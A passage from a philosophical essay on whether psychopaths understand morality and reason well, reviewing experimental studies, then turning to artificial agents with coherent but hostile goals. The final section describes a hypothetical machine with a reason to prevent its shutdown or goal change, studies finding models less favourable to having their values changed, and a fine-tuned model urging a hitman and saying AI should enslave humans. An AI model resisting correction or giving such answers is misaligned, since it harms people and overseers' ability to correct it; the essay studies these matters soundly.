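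### What the Hare checklist measures

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave the modern description of psychopathy in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). His psychopaths could be charming and intelligent, but they lied, felt no guilt and could not love anyone. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris quotes Cleckley's comparison of one patient to a colour-blind man. The patient could talk about goodness and love and say he understood, but Cleckley thought these words had no real meaning for him.

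Most researchers who assess offenders use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. An assessor interviews the person, reads his records and gives him 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 characteristics, for a total between 0 and 40. Hare diagnoses psychopathy at 30 or above. An average person would score 5 or 6, according to the University of Toronto's *Outdated understanding of psychopathy impairs treatment, contributes to stigma*. Some characteristics, such as shallow feelings, lack of remorse and superficial charm, concern emotions and dealings with other people. Others concern an impulsive and antisocial way of life. Two people who score 30 can therefore be quite different.

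Psychopaths are not ideally coherent. Many are impulsive, though whether they also reason badly is a separate question, and the Psychopathy Checklist does not require them to value other people's suffering as Caligula does. They still matter to the dispute because a psychopath who knew that cruelty is wrong and did not care would show that a real person can have moral knowledge without being moved by it. If he did not understand what "wrong" means, he would be more like a deaf man who is indifferent to music, and a Kantian could say that his indifference shows nothing about people who do understand morality.

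Many philosophers concluded that psychopaths do not understand morality. Among those Sackris lists, Jesse Prinz wrote that psychopaths either have no moral concepts or have very different ones from ours, and Michael Smith wrote that they do not really make moral judgments, at least not as other people do. Several philosophers relied on one experiment by the psychologist Robert Blair.

### If the teacher says it's all right

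Blair used the *moral/conventional task*, which psychologists had designed for children. Subjects hear examples of bad behaviour and say whether each would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that children as young as three think talking in class is acceptable if the teacher permits it, but hitting or pulling hair is not. Subjects also tend to regard moral violations as more serious than conventional ones, to think them wrong in other times and places, and to explain why they are wrong by mentioning the harm.

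The task therefore tests whether someone thinks a victim's pain counts against an act regardless of the rules. Blair thought psychopaths lack the normal response to other people's distress, so he expected them to judge hitting much as other people judge talking in class, as wrong only because a rule forbids it.

In 1995, Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in British psychiatric hospitals. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the psychopaths as patients in the legal category of "Psychopathic Disorder". A patient distinguished moral from conventional wrongs if, for example, he said that a teacher's permission would make it acceptable to talk but not to hit someone. The psychopaths were significantly less likely to make this distinction.

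However, the psychopaths failed in the opposite way from the one he expected. If they had thought that hitting was merely against the rules, they should have said that it would be acceptable with permission. Instead, they tended to say that nothing on the list would be acceptable even with permission, including talking in class.

The patients may have been trying to impress the people who could recommend their release, in which case their answers reveal little about what they thought. A defender of Blair can reply that a patient who knew the difference between moral and conventional rules would have had no need to exaggerate, since the ordinary answers would also have made a good impression. But such a patient might still have guessed that the hospital preferred strictness. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and with so few patients, a handful of different answers could have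 changed the result.

### Taking away the reason to exaggerate

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl repeated the task in 2012 with 109 prisoners, whose psychopathy scores varied, and a comparison group from outside prison. To discourage strategic answers, they used a forced-choice version, described in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, and told subjects in advance that half of the acts were wrong even without a rule against them and half were not. A prisoner therefore had nothing to gain by calling every act morally wrong, because half of his answers would obviously be mistaken.

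The total psychopathy score did not predict how well the prisoners performed. IQ helped to predict it, as did some components of psychopathy, including the one that covers lack of remorse and shallow emotion. Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

That conclusion is appropriately cautious. *Psychopaths and blame* points out that the forced choice makes the task easier. A prisoner who knows that half the acts belong in each group can rank the acts by how angry they make people and put the top half in the moral group. He might do this without ever having thought of a victim's pain as a reason. The result for the emotional component also matters, because philosophers are mostly interested in psychopaths' lack of guilt and empathy, not in their criminal records. If only that component affects moral understanding,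 the total score may hide the effect.

### Killing one person to save five

Other experiments use dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In one, you can flip a switch to divert a runaway train towards one person and away from five. In another, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the train's path. Most people are more willing to flip the switch than to push the man. If this reluctance comes from an emotional response that psychopaths lack, they should be more willing than others to push him.

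In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 such dilemmas to 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 healthy men. All three groups said yes more often when the harm was impersonal, like flipping the switch, and their answers did not differ significantly. The psychopaths' emotional responses did seem unusual, since a stressful test raised the hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care about it.

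But the study was too small to rule out a real difference. On four of the 11 dilemmas in which physical harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other groups. With only 14 psychopaths, gaps this large could be real or due to chance. The researchers also counted anyone who scored at least 26 on the checklist as a psychopath, and the group's average was about 27, so some of them would not have met Hare's threshold of 30.

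Another problem is that Cima and colleagues asked participants whether they would do the act, not whether it would be wrong. If psychopaths know what is right but do not care, they should give ordinary answers about what is permissible but unusual answers about what they would do. Yet the psychopaths in the study gave ordinary answers about what they would do. Perhaps they cared more than the paper's title suggests, or perhaps they said what they thought a decent person would say.

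*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes a study in which 102 students answered both questions. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they *would* harm one person to save others, but no more likely to say that this was *acceptable*. These results fit better than the Dutch ones with the idea that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. But the students rated their own traits on a questionnaire, and a student with a high score may not be much like a psychopath in prison.

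### What the studies add up to

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of moral judgment, with 4,376 participants in total. Some studies used dilemmas, and others used tests based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. In these tests, participants say, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and which reasons matter most. Appeals to rights or general principles count as more advanced than appeals to self-interest.

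A separate analysis covered six studies that used a questionnaire about the considerations people find morally relevant. The table gives the correlations with psychopathy, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Unusual moral judgment, both kinds of test | 0.14 |
| Willingness to harm one to save several | 0.16 |
| Less advanced moral reasoning | 0.10, not statistically significant |
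| Concern about harm | −0.26 |
| Concern about fairness | −0.17 |
| Concern about loyalty | −0.07, not statistically significant |

A correlation of 0.14 is small, since it means that differences in psychopathy account for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Even this may be an overestimate, because the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Marshall and colleagues conclude that psychopaths have at most subtle differences in moral judgment, and no pronounced general deficit.

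Their analysis is large but provides limited evidence about severe psychopaths. Only seven of the samples came from prisons or other forensic settings, and these included 373 people, fewer than a tenth of the total. Most of the other participants were students or members of the public. The analysis also left out the moral/conventional task, so it cannot settle the disagreement between Blair and Aharoni.

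On the dilemmas, the researchers counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of deficient moral judgment. But Caligula's benevolent twin, who cares only about reducing suffering, would push the man off the footbridge without hesitation to save the five people on the track, and many utilitarians would agree with her. Her concern for the five would make her look like a psychopath on this test.

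*Concern about harm* is more relevant to Caligula, because it reflects how much weight people give to suffering. Marshall and colleagues treat differences in this concern as preferences, like preferring sweet food to salty food. The correlations support neither Humean constructivism nor realism on this point. A Humean constructivist can accept the comparison with taste, but a realist will say that someone who gives little weight to suffering is making a mistake, even if he passes every test of moral knowledge.

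### Why the results conflict

One reason for the mixed results may be that different psychopathic traits have opposite effects. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports a study of 60 offenders in which four components of Hare's checklist had contrasting relations to their answers to dilemmas. Such effects can cancel out in a total score, so two researchers could test groups with the same total score but different mixtures of traits and reach opposite conclusions.

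Answers to the dilemmas can also reflect several different tendencies. Someone who would push the man may care a lot about the five, care little about the rule against killing, or just prefer acting to doing nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, discusses a method for separating these tendencies. Researchers vary whether acting or refraining brings about the better outcome, and whether a moral rule forbids or demands the action. A person who ignores moral rules will then give a different pattern of answers from one who is trying to save as many people as possible.

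With this method, researchers have repeatedly found that people with more psychopathic traits are less sensitive to moral rules. In one study, some participants said whether they found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic traits affect both people's own standards and their understanding of other people's. If so, it is too simple to say either that psychopaths know moral rules but don't care about them or that they don't know the rules.

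Psychopaths may also respond to wrongdoing differently than other people do. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic prisoners judged accidental harm more leniently than other prisoners did. The person who caused the harm in such cases meant well, so the main ground for criticism is the victim's suffering. *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it* (Dolan 2025) describes research in which people with more psychopathic traits were less willing to punish unfair behaviour, especially when they would lose something by doing so. The researchers attributed this more to self-interest than to a failure to notice the unfairness. But a generous person might also decline to punish, so willingness to punish is a poor measure of how much someone cares about fairness.

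### Did philosophers choose their evidence?

In *Philosophers on Psychopaths* (2017), Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths accuse several philosophers of systematically misinterpreting or simplifying the data, perhaps following social scientists. Many of these philosophers argued that psychopaths lack what they need for moral reasoning and so are not responsible for what they do. Jalava and Griffiths think a careful reading of the studies does not support this.

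A philosopher who cites Blair's experiment and writes only that psychopaths cannot distinguish moral rules from conventional ones leaves out that they erred by being too strict. Readers will naturally imagine patients who saw nothing wrong with hitting people unless a rule forbade it, which is almost the reverse of what the patients said. Critics would also be selective if they cited Aharoni's result for the total score but left out the one for the emotional component.

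Sackris suspects that the specifically moral impairment researchers have looked for in psychopaths does not exist. He argues that people use the same general capacity to judge moral and other questions, so moral judgment cannot fail on its own. Brain scans have not revealed a consistent moral impairment either. According to Sackris, a 2022 analysis of 25 imaging studies reproduced none of an earlier analysis's findings, although the two had 16 publications in common. This counts against confident claims about a damaged moral centre in the brain. But even if people have no separate moral faculty, someone could still be bad at moral judgment in particular, for instance because he pays no attention to other people's feelings.

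In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen goes further, arguing that courts and prisons have misused the diagnosis and should stop assessing offenders for it. In his view, psychopathic offenders are not meaningfully different psychologically from other criminals. Elsewhere, he reads the analysis by Marshall and colleagues as leaving open that psychopaths have moral values and judgments like everyone else's. This reading is a little too strong, since the overall correlation was small but statistically significant. Even if psychopathic offenders are much like other offenders, both groups might differ from people who have never committed a crime.

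Researchers still disagree about how well psychopaths understand morality. *Narrative approaches to the morality of persons with antisocial personalities* (2025) reports that many now think controlled laboratory studies have not settled the question. The evidence no longer supports the confident claim that psychopaths cannot tell right from wrong, but it has not shown that their understanding is normal.

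### Giving the right answer

Even a perfect score on these tests might not show that a psychopath makes moral judgments. An atheist who has studied Catholic doctrine can correctly identify which acts the Church considers sins without believing that anything is a sin. A psychopath might likewise have learned which acts other people call wrong. Forced choice removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it cannot distinguish someone who thinks hitting is wrong from someone who only knows that others think so.

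Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 study, has since tried to get around this problem with a test that is difficult to fake. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes showing prisoners words such as "murder" to see whether the words triggered an automatic negative response in less than a second. Prisoners with low psychopathy scores had this response. In those with high scores, it was much weaker or absent, although they responded normally to unpleasant words unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them, and so do not make moral judgments in the ordinary sense.

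The experiment gives fairly good evidence that psychopaths respond to wrongdoing differently, but Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion also depends on what a moral judgment is. A judge who has tried murder cases for thirty years may no longer react to the word "murder", yet she still thinks murder is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong could answer that she once had the reaction and learned her moral concepts through it. A faster or more sensitive test would not show whether moral judgment requires such a history, because that is a philosophical question.

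None of these experiments tests whether psychopaths have a *reason* not to hurt people, which is what realists and Humeans disagree about in Caligula's case. Replying to a reader, Sinnott-Armstrong says that a psychopath has some reason not to cause intense pain, even if the psychopath underrates or denies it. Street could accept all of Sinnott-Armstrong's data and reply that whether the psychopath has such a reason depends on what he values.

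## Whether psychopaths reason badly, and what that shows about moral rationalism

If moral requirements are requirements of reason, as moral rationalists think, we might expect people who ignore morality to reason badly. In 2002 the American philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that psychopaths don't meet this expectation because their emotions are defective but their reasoning seems sound. Rationalists have replied that psychopaths reason worse than they appear to.

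### Nichols's argument

The argument, which Wonderly, in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, discusses along with the main replies, runs roughly as follows.

1. If people's moral judgments come from their capacity to reason, then people with defective moral judgment should also have defective reasoning.
2. Psychopaths have defective moral judgment.
3. Their reasoning seems normal, but their emotional responses do not.
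4. So human moral judgment does not come from reason alone, and emotion is essential to it.

Nichols based step 2 on Blair's experiment, in which psychopaths failed to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. He thought weak reasoning could not explain this failure, because very young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities do well on the same task.

Nichols's own theory is that judging a harmful act to be wrong requires both a set of rules against harming people and an emotional response to suffering. The emotion alone is not enough, because people are upset by the suffering an earthquake causes but do not think the earthquake has done anything wrong. A psychopath knows the rule against hitting but lacks the feeling that makes hitting seem different from talking in class.

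Later studies have weakened step 2. Marshall and colleagues found only a small relation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment. If psychopaths judge almost normally, there is little deficit in their moral judgment to explain, whether by emotion or by reason.

### What "wrong" means and how people come to judge it

Nichols distinguishes two forms of rationalism. *Conceptual rationalism* is the view that to judge an act wrong is to judge that there is a reason not to do it. *Empirical rationalism* is the psychological claim that human beings make moral judgments using their rational faculties. One can be true without the other, just as a definition of addition can be correct whether or not children learn to add by counting on their fingers.

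The argument from psychopaths' deficits is against empirical rationalism. Nichols has a separate argument against conceptual rationalism, which *Sentimental Rules*, a review of his 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sets out and criticises. He thinks conceptual rationalism implies that anyone who judges an act wrong has some motive not to do it. But we seem able to conceive of an amoralist, who knows that killing is wrong and does not care. Rationalists often answer that the amoralist does not really judge killing to be wrong. Nichols replies that if this were true by definition, it would be obvious to everyone who understood the word "wrong", and it was not obvious to the students he surveyed.

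The reviewer objects that people's assumptions about a concept can conflict, and that some must then be given up, however obvious they seem. So the survey does not show that the students were right about amoralists.

Rationalists also usually claim less than Nichols supposes. Reichlin, in *The Neosentimentalist Argument Against Moral Rationalism*, points out that on their view, moral judgments motivate people only to the extent that those people are rational. A smoker may sincerely believe that she has every reason to quit but, through some failure of rationality, have no inclination to. A psychopath who sincerely judges that cruelty is wrong but is unmoved would be a counterexample only if he were rational, so this dispute also depends on whether psychopaths reason well.

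### A robbery for beer money

Robert Hare, who developed the Psychopathy Checklist, describes a psychopath who was on his way to a party and decided to buy some beer. He realised he had left his wallet at home and did not want to walk back. So he picked up a heavy piece of wood, robbed the nearest petrol station and seriously injured the attendant.

Jeanette Kennett uses cases like this to argue that psychopaths are rational only in the short term, if at all. They choose means out of all proportion to their ends, and they abandon their plans. A psychopath might decide to become a professional athlete and, later the same day, a doctor, without the skills for either career or any plan to acquire them. In *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* (2006), Kennett concludes that rationalism is compatible with the evidence Nichols cites.

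Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, also argues that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired. On her account, practical reason requires a person who wills an end to will the necessary means within her power, find sufficient means or try to make them available, keep her intentions consistent, and avoid actions that would foreseeably defeat her purpose. Psychopaths act impulsively, overestimate their abilities and persist in behaviour that no longer benefits them. Maibom thinks these faults also make it hard for them to test their maxims as Kant recommends.

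Some of these faults have little to do with morality. The robber should have gone home for his wallet because a prison sentence is worse than a walk, and he could see this without caring about the attendant. If he corrected only this mistake, he would be more prudent, but he might still rob a petrol station when he was sure of getting away with it.

Kennett has a better reply, which is that rational agency takes more than finding means to ends. It also requires people to ask whether their desires give them reasons, and to control themselves accordingly. Children begin to develop these abilities around the age when they start to distinguish moral from conventional rules, and Kennett suggests that the two are linked. The timing is some evidence of a link, but children learn many other things at that age. Even if people need self-control to become moral, it doesn't follow that everyone who has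 it will be moved by morality.

In a later paper with Steve Matthews, Kennett argues that psychopaths are not unified agents because they cannot sustain a conception of their own good over time. They sound like Korsgaard's distractible student, Jeremy, who never finishes what he starts. If this description is right, they are very unlike Caligula, who pursues a single aim without wavering.

### Learning when to stop

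Clinicians' stories may be unrepresentative, because people remember the most bizarre cases. Maibom therefore also relies on experiments in which people learn from rewards and punishments. Jurjako and Malatesti (2016) describe several of these experiments in *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy*.

In 1957 the psychologist David Lykken had people work through a "mental maze" with 20 decision points. At each point they chose among four levers. Only one moved them forward, and one of the other three gave an electric shock. Psychopaths were worse than other people at learning not to press the lever that gave the shock, which is called *passive avoidance*.

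Joseph Newman and David Kosson's 1986 study also found poor passive avoidance in psychopathic men. Later studies have often tested passive avoidance by showing participants numbers on a screen. Pressing a button wins points or money for some numbers and loses them for others, and participants must learn by trial and error which are which. Pressing for a losing number counts as a passive-avoidance error.

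Psychopaths tended to keep playing for too long in a card game that Newman, Patterson and Kosson devised in 1987. Players start with ten chips and can stop whenever they like. They win a chip if they turn over a face card and lose one if they turn over a number card, and the chance of losing rises by ten percentage points after every ten cards. If the chance of losing starts at 10 per cent, a player can expect to gain 8 chips from the first ten cards, then 6, 4 and 2, so after 40 cards she should have about 30 chips. She should break even on the next ten cards and lose more than she wins after that. If she plays all 100 cards, she should expect to end with nothing.

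Another test, the Iowa gambling task, uses four decks of cards. In two of them, every ten cards win the player $1,000 in play money but lose her $1,250, for a net loss of $250. In the other two, every ten cards win only $500 but lose $250, for a net gain of $250. Over 100 choices, most people learn to prefer the decks with the net gain, but psychopaths chose the losing decks more often and lost more.

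### Irrational or uninformed?

Jurjako and Malatesti doubt that these mistakes show irrationality. They imagine a colour-blind man who has to respond to yellow circles and ignore red squares on a green screen. He does well because he can see the circles but not the squares. When the rule changes and he has to respond to the squares, he is slow to learn. He lacks information he needs, like Bernard Williams's man who drinks petrol believing it is gin, so we would not call him irrational.

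Two leading theories of psychopathy imply that psychopaths are in a similar position. According to Newman's, they focus so hard on the reward they are pursuing that they miss signs of trouble. According to Blair's, their brains do not mark bad options with the feelings that would normally warn people off. Both theories suggest that psychopaths would take better means to their ends if they had the relevant information in a form they could use.

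Some experiments support this. Psychopaths play the card game as well as other people if they can see their net winnings and have to pause before each choice. They also learn normally which numbers to avoid when the task has only punishments and no rewards to distract them.

Maibom could answer that if a short pause is enough for psychopaths to take in the information, they were able to do so all along. Jurjako and Malatesti reply that the pause changes the task by making people attend deliberately to something that others notice automatically, and that someone who lacks the automatic response cannot be expected to know when to look. Their reply is plausible for a game lasting a few minutes, but less plausible for a man who has gone to prison five times for acting on impulse. He has had years to notice that he misses warnings, and if he wants to stay free, learning to pause is a means he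 could take.

Jurjako and Malatesti conclude only that the experiments leave the question undecided. But who is right hardly matters for finding a real Caligula. Caligula is both coherent and fully informed, so anyone who reasons badly or misses relevant information fails to match him.

### How large the deficits are

Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, combined 94 samples, with 7,340 participants, from studies of whether psychopaths have trouble changing a course of action they have settled into. The correlation between psychopathy and this difficulty was 0.20, so psychopathy accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in performance. At that correlation, roughly a third of non-psychopaths would do worse than the average psychopath. They also found signs that studies with negative results had gone unpublished, so the true relation may be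 weaker.

The deficit does not appear in every group either. In *Emotion facilitation and passive avoidance learning in psychopathic female offenders*, Vitale, MacCoon and Newman (2011) gave women in a Wisconsin prison a passive-avoidance task on which psychopathic men had done badly. The psychopathic women did no worse than the others. If poor learning explained why psychopaths are immoral, the immorality of these psychopathic women would need a different explanation.

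In *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* (2013), De Brito, Viding and colleagues asked whether the deficits are specific to psychopathy. They tested 17 violent offenders with psychopathy, 28 violent offenders who had antisocial personality disorder but not psychopathy, and 21 men with no criminal record. The three groups were similar in age and IQ. In one task, the men saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, guessed the colour of the box that hid a token, and bet points on their guess. Both groups of offenders took longer to decide than the men with no criminal record, but chose the less likely colour more often. They did not bet more, and were no more impatient to place their bets. The offenders were also slower to adapt when a choice that had been winning began to lose.

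These results are awkward for Nichols, because the psychopaths did not reason normally, but they do not help Maibom much. The other offenders reasoned just as badly, so poor reasoning cannot explain what distinguishes psychopaths, such as their lack of remorse. It might help explain why both groups kept committing violent crimes. But the study included only 17 psychopaths, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the two groups.

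Evidence about planning also fits Kennett's account poorly. De Brito and colleagues note that most earlier studies found no planning deficit in psychopathic offenders compared with other offenders. But laboratory tests of planning are short puzzles, and someone who can plan several moves ahead may still be unable to stick to a career.

More recent results are mixed. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* (2019) compared people with high and low psychopathic tendencies on a task in which they learned when to respond and when to hold back, and found no significant difference in their errors. *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* (2022) found that the more psychopathic violent offenders were, the less signals of something unpleasant held them back. Yet violent offenders as a group responded much as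 non-offenders did. In another paper, Jurjako and Malatesti argue that the data do not show general failures of rationality across situations. This seems right, since a small change in the task can make the deficit disappear.

### Could feeling be part of reason?

Rationalists can also answer Nichols without claiming that psychopaths are bad at planning or gambling. They can say that responding properly to reasons involves feeling, so an emotional deficit is also a rational one. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, considers this the better defence. It has a precedent in Kant, who thought people need moral feeling to be receptive to the demands of reason. Maibom has similarly argued that psychopaths' weak fear damages a rational ability if it prevents them from learning through punishment.

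The review of Nichols's book adds that his own theory allows for this. Perhaps human beings can recognise certain reasons only if they have had certain feelings, just as they can recognise certain facts about colour only if they have had working eyes. The recognition could still be an exercise of reason.

But rationalists who take this route have to say which feelings reason requires. Fear helps people avoid losses whatever their aims are, so even Caligula has a use for it. Compassion helps people who want to relieve suffering, but it would get in Caligula's way. If reason requires only the feelings that serve any aim, an agent can have all of them and still be cruel. If it also requires compassion, psychopaths and Caligula are both irrational, but a Humean will reply that the rationalist has put a moral demand into the definition of reason. Zavaliy (2012) presents a similar dilemma in *On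 Rational Amoralists*, arguing that calling amoral people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic.

### What would count against rationalism

Psychopaths who reason badly are not coherent villains, so they cannot show that such a villain is possible. As with inconsistent tyrants, their example would support the Kantian only if better reasoning made them less cruel. A treatment that taught psychopaths to plan and to learn from punishment would be a useful test. If they became kinder even when they could get away with cruelty, rationalists would have evidence that good reasoning leads people to morality. Humeans would have evidence against this if the psychopaths only became better at avoiding arrest.

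Some psychopaths may reason as well as most people. If so, they show that someone of ordinary rationality can be unmoved by other people's suffering, but Korsgaard and Smith can accept this because their claims are about fully rational agents. Doing well on an IQ test and a card-choice task does not show that a psychopath has followed his reflection as far as it goes. Even a psychopath who had done this would be a poor match for Caligula, since, as Wonderly points out, actual psychopaths are not especially sadistic.

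Empirical rationalism is the form most open to refutation by experiment. It would be seriously undermined if researchers found people who reasoned well, both in the laboratory and in running their own lives, but whose moral judgment was clearly defective. The case against it would be stronger if restoring these people's emotional responses repaired their moral judgment without changing their other reasoning. Rationalists would have to say beforehand which abilities they count as reason, since otherwise they could treat any missing emotion as a missing part of reason. Psychopaths are not such a clear case, because the evidence for both their moral deficits and their sound reasoning is too mixed. Maibom herself has since warned against drawing quick conclusions from research on them.

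Conceptual rationalism is about what moral judgments mean, so no discovery about psychopaths' learning or emotions could refute it directly. It would be false if someone who fully understood the word "wrong" could judge, without confusion, that an act was wrong for a person who had no reason to avoid it. Foot thought this was possible. How people use the word is relevant evidence, but a survey alone cannot settle the matter, as the students' answers showed.

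A rationalist who accepts the conceptual claim usually also makes a substantive one, that everyone actually has the reasons that moral judgments attribute to them. Zarpentine finds both claims in Smith's work and uses psychopaths against the substantive one. On Smith's account of reasons, a single person who was fully informed, perfectly coherent and still unmoved would refute it, but nobody has shown that any psychopath meets this description. The conceptual claim implies that a psychopath's cruelty is wrong only if he has a reason to avoid it. If the substantive claim turned out to be false and he had no such reason, keeping the conceptual claim would mean accepting that his cruelty was not wrong. Zarpentine suggests that we may then have to give up the conceptual claim too, to save morality.

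## Artificial agents with coherent but hostile goals

Actual psychopaths are poor matches for Caligula, partly because many plan badly. A machine might match him better, since engineers could try to build one that plans well and has a single goal. Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. An extremely intelligent machine's only final goal could be, for example, to count the grains of sand on a particular island or to make as many paperclips as possible.

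Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### Capability and reasons

The orthogonality thesis resembles Possibility, the claim that an informed and coherent agent's values could give him no reason against torture. Reversing a consistent agent's preferences leaves them consistent, which supports both claims.

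But Bostrom's thesis is about what an agent can do and what motivates it, whereas Possibility is about its reasons. A Kantian can therefore reject Possibility and still accept the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom allows for this when he discusses Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom says the man may be irrational but could still be excellent at planning. Someone could also accept Possibility and reject the orthogonality thesis, if she thought that only fairly simple minds could remain cruel.

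*The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, many combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. Bostrom's paper already contains the reply that a machine could plan perfectly but lack whatever ability it takes to grasp moral truths fully. So the objection needs the further claim that skill at planning brings moral understanding. A machine that wanted paperclips could use knowledge of what people consider wrong to predict their behavior, without judging anything to be wrong itself.

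### What each theory implies about a hostile machine

In *Subjectivism and moral authority*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a machine whose only goal is paperclips as a toy model of the view that what you should do depends on what you happen to care about. He then asks whether this view can explain the authority that morality seems to have.

According to Humean constructivism, if a machine values paperclips in Street's sense, and melting down a hospital would produce more of them, it has conclusive reason to melt down the hospital and makes no mistake in doing so. If it doesn't value anything in her sense, it has no reasons at all, so it can't be ignoring any. Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals help achieve almost any final goal. A machine will probably make fewer paperclips if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, so for a Humean, a machine that values paperclips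 has a genuine reason to prevent both.

Korsgaard thinks that everyone who acts for a reason is committed to valuing humanity. If she is right, the hostile machine is inconsistent, but this need not make it less capable. It could still write software, predict what people will do and plan an attack on them. A Kantian might say that it is too defective to count as an agent, but it may not need to be one to do these things, since chess programs beat grandmasters without being agents in Korsgaard's sense.

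The inconsistency would protect people only if the machine noticed it and resolved it by giving up its hostile goal. It might not, on Bostrom's argument, because a machine that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if it stops wanting them, which gives it a motive to leave the inconsistency unresolved. The Kantian can call this a bad reason, but the machine might still act on it.

Realists think the machine has a reason to stop, whatever its goal. It might never discover this reason, or might discover it and not care. Carlsmith's *Alienation and meta-ethics* describes beings who understand everything and learn that reality favours helium, which they themselves do not value. One reader commented that in their position he would conclude that something was wrong with his own motivation. But a machine could agree that it ought to care about people and carry on as before, as Caligula can.

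Without a further premise, none of these theories implies that a capable machine would be safe. The Kantian must assume that capable machines will notice their inconsistencies and correct them in the right direction, and the realist must assume that they will recognise independent reasons and be moved by them. Both assumptions are about how machines behave, so experiments can provide evidence about them. The orthogonality thesis does not show that anyone is likely to build a hostile machine, since Bostrom claims only that such a machine is possible.

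### How well a model's preferences fit together

Most of the evidence comes from language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 of these models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They tested whether the models' preferences were transitive by looking for cycles among sets of three outcomes. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent.

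Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected value of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked outcome more than 60 per cent of the time.

Some of these preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. Larger models were also less favourable to having their values changed, though Mazeika and colleagues did not find that they actively resisted such changes. But larger models tended to rank outcomes lower when they gave an AI coercive power, which one would not expect of Caligula.

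The models' preferences also became more alike as the models became more capable. This somewhat resembles Michael Smith's prediction that fully informed and coherent agents would converge on the same desires, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because they learned from much of the same text. A proper test would need to start with models that have very different goals and check whether better reasoning brings those goals together.

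Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the models' values are as coherent as these results suggest. One can often fit a numerical scale to a fixed set of choices, but real values should also extend to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each to form seven-step ladders. A ladder might run from slightly slowing the decline of a species to saving it completely. They compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent values should choose a higher step at least as often as a lower one against the same alternative.

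Across 16 versions of various models, only 59.5 per cent of the comparisons met this standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, 80.1 per cent, when it reasoned before answering. The models did seem to recognise the order of the steps, since they chose the higher one about 97 per cent of the time when directly comparing two steps from the same ladder.

Bigger models were not reliably more consistent, but reasoning often helped. It raised the score of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, above the 41.3 per cent that the full-sized version scored without reasoning. But it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

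This test is strict because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. Most of the ladders still rose overall. The two studies are therefore compatible. The models' preferences mostly fit together but often become inconsistent when the options change slightly. Newer models may well do better, but that would not show that their values were good, because a machine that consistently preferred more suffering would get a perfect score on a ladder of tortures ordered by pain.

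### Models trained on bad examples

Researchers can also make a model's behaviour worse and study the result. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. For instance, it advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, and it declared that AI should enslave humans. About 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of questions were *misaligned*, meaning harmful or otherwise contrary to what its developers intended, compared with none before the training. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

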